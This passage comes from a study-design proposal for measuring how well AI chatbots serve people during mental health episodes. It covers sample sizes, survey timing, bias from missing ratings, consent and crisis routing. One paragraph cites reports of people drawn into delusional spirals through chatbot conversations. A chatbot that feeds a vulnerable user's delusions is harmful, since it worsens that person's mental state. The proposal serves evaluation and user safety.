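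Training the same model twice can give different results, so researchers should train each version several times. The design covers only one kind of pooling. To test the effect of combining different people's judgements, they would need to label each judgement with the rater who made it.

The second phase would need more people than the simple calculation suggests, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each participant supplied five episode conversations, and the outcomes of any two from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 812 conversations from roughly 160 people to assess one model as precisely as they could with 369 independent conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% between two models, they would need about 350 independent episode conversations with each.

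### What to ask, and when

Participants could take a one-minute survey a few times a week and after each conversation. It would ask how they are, how much they can take in and whether the AI's answer helped. Researchers should agree with each person beforehand on what counts as an episode for them, because outsiders disagree about severity. In *K-Bench*, pairs of clinicians who read the same transcript agreed on the level of suicide risk only 66% of the time.

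A rating given during an episode shows whether the person could use the answer, but approval in the moment can be misleading. Participants should therefore rate a sample of the conversations again after recovery, with the transcript in front of them. Researchers should report the two ratings separately, because averaging them means assuming how much each judgement should count. They should also collect delayed ratings of conversations that took place outside an episode, since people may judge any past conversation differently once they know how things turned out.

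Some outcomes can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. If a chatbot helped someone with an official letter, researchers could check whether the person understood what the letter required and met the deadline. Morrin (2026) recommends measuring what changes after a chatbot conversation, such as people's certainty about their beliefs, their desire to keep talking and their sleep, because similar words can reflect very different states of mind.

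Existing chat logs might give a first estimate with less work. Tech Policy Press describes interviews with nine people who had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots. More than half had first used the chatbot for practical work, so their chat histories may include ordinary conversations as well as those from the episode. But researchers find such people because something went wrong, so their logs would probably exaggerate how much worse people are served during an episode.

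### Missing ratings

People are likely to skip surveys when they feel worst. Suppose 60 out of 100 conversations during episodes go well, and participants rate 80% of the good ones but only 40% of the bad ones. Researchers would receive 48 good ratings and 16 bad ones, and calculate a success rate of 75% instead of 60%. If ratings from ordinary days were complete and showed a 90% success rate, the measured difference would be 15 points instead of 30.

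Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for the missing ratings, because whether people leave a rating depends on the very thing the study is trying to measure. Researchers can at least report the lowest and highest possible success rates, which are 48% and 84% with 36 ratings missing. To narrow that range, they could offer a one-tap survey, phone a random sample of people who didn't respond, or ask for the missing ratings after recovery. Some people will also stop using the chatbot during an episode, so the regular surveys should ask whether participants needed help and didn't try to get it.

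### Consent and safety

Participants should give consent while they are well, after researchers discuss with them what the study will do during an episode. If someone then asks to leave during an episode, researchers should stop at once, even if the person had earlier asked them not to. After recovery, they can ask whether the person wants to return and whether the study may keep their data. Stamatis and colleagues used only transcripts from users who had opted in, removed identifying details and had approval from an ethics board. The study proposed here would also keep a dated record of each person's episodes, which researchers should store separately from names and conversations.

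The experiment should assign models at random only for ordinary tasks, such as letters, appointments and budgets, because it would be wrong to give someone in danger a randomly chosen model. Anyone who shows any sign of danger should be moved to the same human support, whichever model they had. An independent board could stop the study if one model did clearly worse. For the most severe crises, simulated users would remain the safer way to compare models.

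Researchers would still have to count each transfer to human support as an outcome of the model the person was talking to before the transfer. If they dropped those conversations, a model that made people's condition worse could look better because its worst conversations would be missing from the data.
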